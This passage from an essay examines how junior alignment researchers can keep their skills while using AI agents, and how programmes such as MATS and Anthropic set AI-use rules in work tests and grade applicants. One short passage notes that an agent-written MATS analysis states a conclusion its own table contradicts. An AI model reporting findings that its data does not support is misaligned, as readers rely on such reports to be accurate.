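| Read raw replies and interpret the results | The junior reaches a view, then asks an agent for rival explanations | 5 | 4 |
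| Explain the agent's code | The junior, to the mentor | 1 | 0 |
| Look for planted errors without AI | The junior | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 27 | 17 |

The junior delegates the loading code and the plots to the agent because mistakes there are often visible and most people learn little from writing them again. If the junior has never launched a job on a GPU, they should run the first model themselves and delegate the other fifteen. They write the scoring rule by hand because a mistake there could change the paper's conclusion without causing a crash. They form a view before asking the agent for rival explanations, which gives them practice at thinking of the formatting problem themselves. The agent may still catch it if they don't.

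### The cost in speed

In this example, learning takes ten extra hours in the first week, a quarter of a 40-hour week. Later weeks should take only five extra hours each, because the noise function and scoring rule already exist and the junior doesn't have to write and debug them by hand. Over a twelve-week fellowship, the total is 65 hours, or about 14% of the junior's working time, and more if they have to learn several new methods.

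A junior whom employers judge by what they produce in three months would take a real risk by giving up that time. Their mentor could help by agreeing to the plan at the start and mentioning in references what the junior can do unaided. The explanations also take up the mentor's already scarce time. The junior could give them during part of an existing weekly meeting, or two juniors could explain code to each other, though they might share the same misunderstandings.

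A more basic objection is that agents may make these skills obsolete before the junior recovers the 65 hours. If the fellowship ends in March 2027 and the skills then save two hours a week, the junior would recover that time by about November 2027, before OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated researcher. At one hour a week, it would take until June 2028. The saving could also come all at once, if the junior catches an error that would have set the team back two weeks.

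For people who expect agents to take over soon, writing code by hand is the first practice to drop, since it takes the most time and agents already write short functions well. Predicting results is worth continuing even on a very short timeline, because a surprising result is a reason to check the script they are using now.

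## Rules on AI use in training programmes and work tests

Junior researchers who have these skills still have to show them to a mentor or employer. Many alignment programmes and employers have far more applicants than places, so they use work tests, which are samples of real or realistic work meant to predict how well someone would do the job. Organisers must decide whether to allow AI in the test, and their choice changes what the score measures.

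### Forbidding, allowing and requiring AI

Suppose the team behind the sandbagging project gives each job applicant the scoring script, 500 raw replies from a model that scored 25%, and three hours to decide whether the model is sandbagging. The script contains the "Answer:" bug, so the right conclusion is that the score is meaningless.

If the team forbids AI, the test measures what applicants notice and work out by themselves. The best reason for a ban is that the team already has agents and needs people who can catch what the agents miss. Work done with AI is a poor guide to that ability, as the exam results in the Turkish school trial suggest. The main problem with a ban is undetected cheating. An applicant at home can paste the script into a model, and honest applicants then have to compete with the model's work. A live interview would make cheating harder, but few interviews last three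 hours.

If the team allows AI, the test measures what applicants and their tools produce together, which is closer to the job. The main risk is that 200 applicants give the files to the same strong model, it finds the bug, and the team receives 200 nearly identical reports. If the model misses the bug, the test becomes useful again, because only applicants who read the replies themselves will find it. A test that allows AI therefore works best when the task is slightly too hard for the best model, which the team would have to recheck after every major model release.

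The team could also require people to use AI, for example by giving everyone an agent's finished report and asking what is wrong with it. This measures how well people direct and check AI, a skill they would use every day. iMocha's *How can a candidate take AI-Assisted Coding assessment?* describes a commercial coding test that gives candidates one score for their code and another for how well they worked with the assistant. The second score is harder to justify, because someone who solves the problem in ten minutes without using the assistant might get a low one.

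When applicants use their own AI, someone who pays for a company's best model has an advantage over someone on a free plan, and an employer could mistake that advantage for skill. HireRoo's *Working in AI collaboration format* describes a partial solution, in which each exam comes with a fixed set of models and a spending limit. Some candidates will still have more experience with those models than others.

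### The rules organisations have published

Neel Nanda's rule for his MATS stream (a group of fellows working under one mentor or team) was among the most permissive. In August 2025, he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and to write up what they learned. He strongly recommended using AI for coding, writing or anything else, because he wanted to know how well they would do research with the tools they would really use. He held them responsible for the quality of their code and writing, and said he would reject documents that read like "LLM slop".

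That last rule can be enforced without an AI detector because it concerns how the document reads, not how the applicant produced it. Letting people choose their own problem also makes identical outputs less likely. After the test, Nanda put about 32 of the best applicants through a five-week online phase that ended with a two-week project in pairs, and about eight of them got a place. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) advertises another round with the same kind of online phase.

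By contrast, Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) requires candidates to complete take-home tests and live interviews without AI unless told otherwise. They should write the first draft of their application themselves and may then use Claude to polish it, but not to invent experience. Anthropic uses Claude to draft interview questions and transcribe interviews, but doesn't let it make hiring decisions.

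MATS is stricter than Anthropic about written applications. Its *Frequently asked questions*, for the cohort starting in January 2027, forbids applicants to use a language model for any part of the application unless a particular test or form permits it. MATS monitors for this and may disqualify people. An applicant who follows Anthropic's advice to polish a draft with Claude would break this rule by sending the same draft to MATS.

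The exception for particular tests matters because MATS has supplied AI in at least one of them. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes a coding test for the autumn 2026 cohort that came with an AI assistant and mostly involved writing good evaluations of model outputs. The applicant found the assistant "frustratingly stupid" and scored 435 out of 600, which they thought was near the bottom of the range. They still got a place with OpenAI's safety team, after an interview in which they presented a paper they had received the day before. This is one person's experience, but it illustrates the risk that when a test supplies the AI, the score may partly measure patience with a bad tool.

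ARENA, a four-to-five-week London course in machine-learning engineering for AI safety, looks for people who code well in Python. Applicants complete a form, a coding assessment and an interview. The call for applicants for the October 2026 course has no rule on using AI in the assessment. Unless the assessment itself includes one, cautious applicants may avoid AI while others use it freely.

Organisations outside alignment have tried other rules. The *AI and LLM Usage Policy* of TARDIS, a research software project, lets contributors use AI if they disclose it and can explain the code, and disqualifies anyone who hides their use of AI or can't explain the result. This suits alignment research, where somebody has to answer for the script behind a conclusion, but mentors have to spend time questioning people about their code. CodePath, which teaches programming, has a different rule for each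 of the two questions in its *AI301 Readiness Assessment*, the entrance test for one of its courses. Applicants may use AI to debug an app, because they will work with AI throughout the course, but not to answer the question about prompting, perhaps because a model could write the prompt for them. The College Board, the American organisation that runs the SAT, also decides case by case and states the rule in each exercise it gives to job candidates.

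Rules for people already on a programme are meant instead to make sure they get practice. A university software course described on the neu-se (2026) site restricts AI in early individual work and permits it in the later team project. Teachers may question students about any code they submit. JRaviLab's *LLM use guidelines for research trainees* advises trainees to do a task themselves if AI would spare them a struggle that builds understanding. Under these guidelines, having mastered a task is an acceptable reason to use AI for it, but finding it difficult is a bad one. A programme that restricts AI during training could still reasonably allow it in a selection test, because the test, unlike the training, is meant to predict performance rather than improve it.

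### Anthropic's performance engineering test

Anthropic's performance engineers, who make models run faster on the company's chips, have let applicants use AI in their test, an exception to the company's general ban. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (January 2026), Hume explained how successive Claude models had forced him to keep redesigning the test.

Hume wrote the first version of the test in two weeks, after a hiring appeal in November 2023 brought in more promising people than Anthropic could interview. Applicants got a slow program running on a simulated chip and four hours to speed it up. The chip could do several things at once, but the program did them one after another. This left so many possible improvements that even strong applicants rarely found them all. Hume let applicants use AI because engineers would use it on the job and because he expected models to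 struggle with longer tasks.

Over 1,000 people have taken the test since early 2024, and it has helped Anthropic hire dozens of engineers. Hume thinks scores predict job performance. The person with by far the highest score in the first batch soon found a way around a bug that was blocking a launch, and several of the best engineers came straight from university with little on their CVs. But he gives no figures comparing the two, and Anthropic cannot observe how the people it rejected would have done.

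By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have scored higher by giving the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Then an early version of Claude Opus 4 beat almost everyone's four-hour result. Hume found where Opus 4 began to struggle and started the second version of the test there. He added new features to the chip, removed a part that Claude had already solved, and cut the time to two hours, mainly because applicants had trouble setting aside four hours. The new version put more weight on clever ideas and less on debugging and writing a lot of code.

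It lasted several months. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 passed in under an hour, then stopped because it wrongly concluded, as most people had, that the chip's memory was too slow for any further improvement. When Hume told it how fast a solution could be, it found the trick. After two hours, its score matched the best any human had achieved in that time, which was set by someone who had also relied heavily on Claude.

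Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI from the test. He didn't think he could enforce a ban, and he wanted people to be able to stand out while using AI, as they would at work. Others suggested passing only applicants who did much better than Claude alone. But people typically spent half of the two hours reading the problem, and Claude would be far ahead by then, so their best strategy might have been to let Claude work and watch.

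Hume next tried a different optimisation problem, based on one of the hardest he had solved at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.5 found a shortcut he hadn't thought of. When he changed the problem to block the shortcut, Claude failed at first, but solved it once he gave it more time to think. Hume realised that many engineers had struggled with similar problems, so Claude had probably learned from their solutions.

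As of January 2026, the test consists of puzzles with a tiny, strange instruction set, inspired by a series of programming games. Applicants must solve each puzzle with as few instructions as possible. Hume deliberately supplied no debugging tools, so applicants have to decide whether to add a few print statements or have a model build a proper debugger. Opus 4.5 failed the puzzle he tried on it, while colleagues who knew the puzzles less well than he did could outperform it. He says early scores are consistent with the quality of applicants' past work.

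Hume gave up realism in the work test. He describes the engineers' current job as debugging hard problems, designing systems and working out how to verify them, and simplifying Claude's code. Most of these skills seem likely to stay valuable, but Hume says they are hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared background. So Anthropic now tests people on unfamiliar puzzles and hopes that those who do well will also be good at the job. They may be, but a few early scores are weak evidence. The puzzles may also have stopped working as a test, because Anthropic has since released several stronger models.

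Hume also published the original test for anyone to try without a time limit, because the best human solution was still well ahead of Claude's. Opus 4.5 reached 1,790 clock cycles in a casual session, where fewer is better, and 1,487 after 11.5 hours. Anyone who got below 1,487 could write to Anthropic about a job. But Claude later reached 1,363 in a better setup, so the challenge may already have the same problem as the timed versions.

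### How MATS scored its applicants in 2026

There is much more data on MATS, from 31 analyses of its selection process completed in May 2026 (MATS, 2026). MATS almost certainly published them, because they use individual applicants' scores and mentors' private evaluations, refer to the scoring formula as "our composite", and include recommendations for the next cohort. However, the overview lists no author and isn't on MATS's own website. Someone at MATS probably produced the analyses with Claude, since they cite a CLAUDE.md file, which people use to give instructions to Claude Code.

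Some of the conclusions have the same faults as other agent-written research. MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* concludes that successful applicants did visibly better on a policy writing test, but in its own table both groups have an average of 3.2 and a median of 3.5. It makes sense to trust the tables more than the text around them. Checks before the analysis also caught a bug that would have left the data on mentors' rankings empty without raising an error.

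MATS made roughly 120 offers to about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort. Language models screened the applications and then graded them. For people who wanted to do experimental research, the combined score was 50% research skills, 35% technical skills and 15% soft skills. The technical skills score was 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% maths. People with high scores could apply to individual mentors, who ranked the applicants they wanted. MATS now forbids applicants to write with language models so that it can assess what they can do themselves, and grading with models doesn't conflict with that aim.

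MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* tests the formula against mentors' choices. Among the 791 experimental applicants who reached the mentors, an applicant ranked by at least one mentor had a higher combined score than an unranked applicant in about 68% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 82% among all experimental applicants, but this is inflated because most people with low scores never reached a mentor.

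MATS had chosen its composite weights by judgment. When MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* fitted them to mentors' rankings, research skills got 57%, maths 23%, software engineering 15%, soft skills 5% and machine-learning engineering 0%. This is weak support for the view that engineering is losing value relative to research judgment, because the calculation covers only 65 ranked applicants, all of whom had already passed a screen that rewarded engineering. People who are good at software engineering also tend to be good at machine-learning engineering, so the formula can't easily separate the two.

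### What the coding and research-taste tests predicted

In the research-taste test, applicants evaluated a research direction in a fictional scenario about nanobots. Among the 393 people analysed, the test predicted mentors' rankings about as well as the combined score did (63% compared with 62%). The two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so the test seems to measure something that the graded applications missed. Using both raised the figure to 67%, according to MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, though the confidence interval just includes no improvement. The coding test predicted rankings slightly less well, at 61%, and added hardly anything to the combined score.

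These figures don't show that either test identifies good researchers. Mentors may have looked at the scores when they ranked applicants, in which case the scores would predict the rankings even if they measured nothing useful. Mentors apparently did see which applicants MATS had labelled as cheating on the research-taste test by misusing AI. These 24 people scored 64.2 on average, almost exactly the same as the top tier of honest applicants. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that mentors ranked only three of the 24, compared with 47% of that top tier.

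So AI could do well on at least this test of research taste. Nobody knows how many people cheated without being caught. If MATS caught only half of those who cheated, another 24 went unnoticed, and if they scored about as well as those who were caught, many of them would be among the 55 in the top tier.

A better way to judge a test is by how mentors rate people after working with them. Those ratings didn't exist for the summer 2026 cohort, but MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports them for the three cohorts before it, which all took the same commercial coding test. The second column below uses the same measure as before to compare people MATS admitted with people it didn't.

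| Cohort | How often the admitted applicant had the higher coding score | Correlation between coding score and mentors' later ratings | Fellows with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 71% | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8 | 70% | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9 | 78% | 0.02 | 71 |

The test predicted admission but not how well fellows did. The three correlations combine to about −0.09 (95% confidence interval roughly −0.23 to 0.06), so any positive relationship among fellows is probably weak.

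These correlations don't show that coding skill is unimportant, because they cover only people MATS admitted, and selection can hide a relationship between coding skill and mentors' ratings. Suppose a programme marks coding and research out of 10 and admits everyone with a total of at least 14. A fellow with 5 for coding must have at least 9 for research, while a fellow with 10 for coding may have only 4. The weaker coders among the fellows are then better researchers on average, which could cancel out the benefit of coding well even if coding helps everyone. In addition, mentors rated research execution, knowledge of the field and commitment to its mission, but didn't rate coding separately.

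Even so, a test that doesn't distinguish good fellows from better ones is little help in choosing among people who are all close to getting in. The analysis recommends dropping the coding test or giving it less weight. The autumn applicant's test was already different, and MATS still lists a three-to-five-hour coding assessment for the cohort starting in January 2027.

The combined score also did poorly when checked against an outside test. Anthropic and OpenAI run a joint MATS stream with its own five-hour engineering test, which 87 applicants completed. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of 0.05 between the combined score and the test score, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.26. This comparison has the same weakness, because the 87 applicants had all done well enough to receive the test, so their combined scores were fairly similar.

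Perhaps no application predicts research performance very well. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, everything MATS knew about applicants beforehand explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts. The paper's text gives a figure below 25% for every cohort, which contradicts the last two numbers. These figures are probably too high, because a formula fitted to about 60 people picks up some chance patterns. The rest of the variation depends on things such as the project, the mentor's standards, and whether the mentor and researcher get along. This is a good argument for longer trials like Nanda's, though they take more of mentors' time.

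### AI-written text in applications

MATS ran the summer applicants' written answers through Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that 772 of 2,104 applicants (37%) had at least one answer that scored 0.9 or more out of 1. The share varied by question, from about half for questions on technical governance to roughly a third for those on experimental research and 7–12% for writing samples, many of which people had probably written before.

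The 37% is the share of applicants with at least one flagged answer, not the share who had AI write their application. The detector can miss AI text that somebody has rewritten, and it can wrongly flag people who wrote an answer themselves and used AI to correct the English. MATS notes that the second error is a particular risk for non-native speakers.

Even a low error rate matters if a flag can lead to disqualification. The detector flagged about 1,400 of roughly 5,000 answers. MATS doesn't report an error rate, but assuming the detector wrongly flags 1% of the answers that people write themselves, about 36 of those flags were mistakes. Those mistakes would barely change the 37%, but they could disqualify dozens of honest people.

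Applicants with flagged text did worse. All applicants had to explain which AI risks they considered most important. Mentors ranked 9.7% of those whose explanation looked human-written and 5.1% of those whose explanation looked AI-written. The overview attributes the gap to reviewers implicitly penalising AI text, but the detailed analysis leaves the cause open. AI may have made the answers worse by making them vague and generic. Or people who leave the writing to AI may be less experienced or less interested in MATS, and would have done just as badly writing their own answers. The gap was smaller among people who reached the mentors, as we'd expect if most of the weaker applicants had already dropped out.

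The analysis recommended a more explicit policy on AI use, both as a deterrent and in fairness to applicants, and MATS's current rule is explicit. MATS could test whether a flag itself hurts applicants by showing the detector's scores to a random half of its reviewers and hiding them from the rest.
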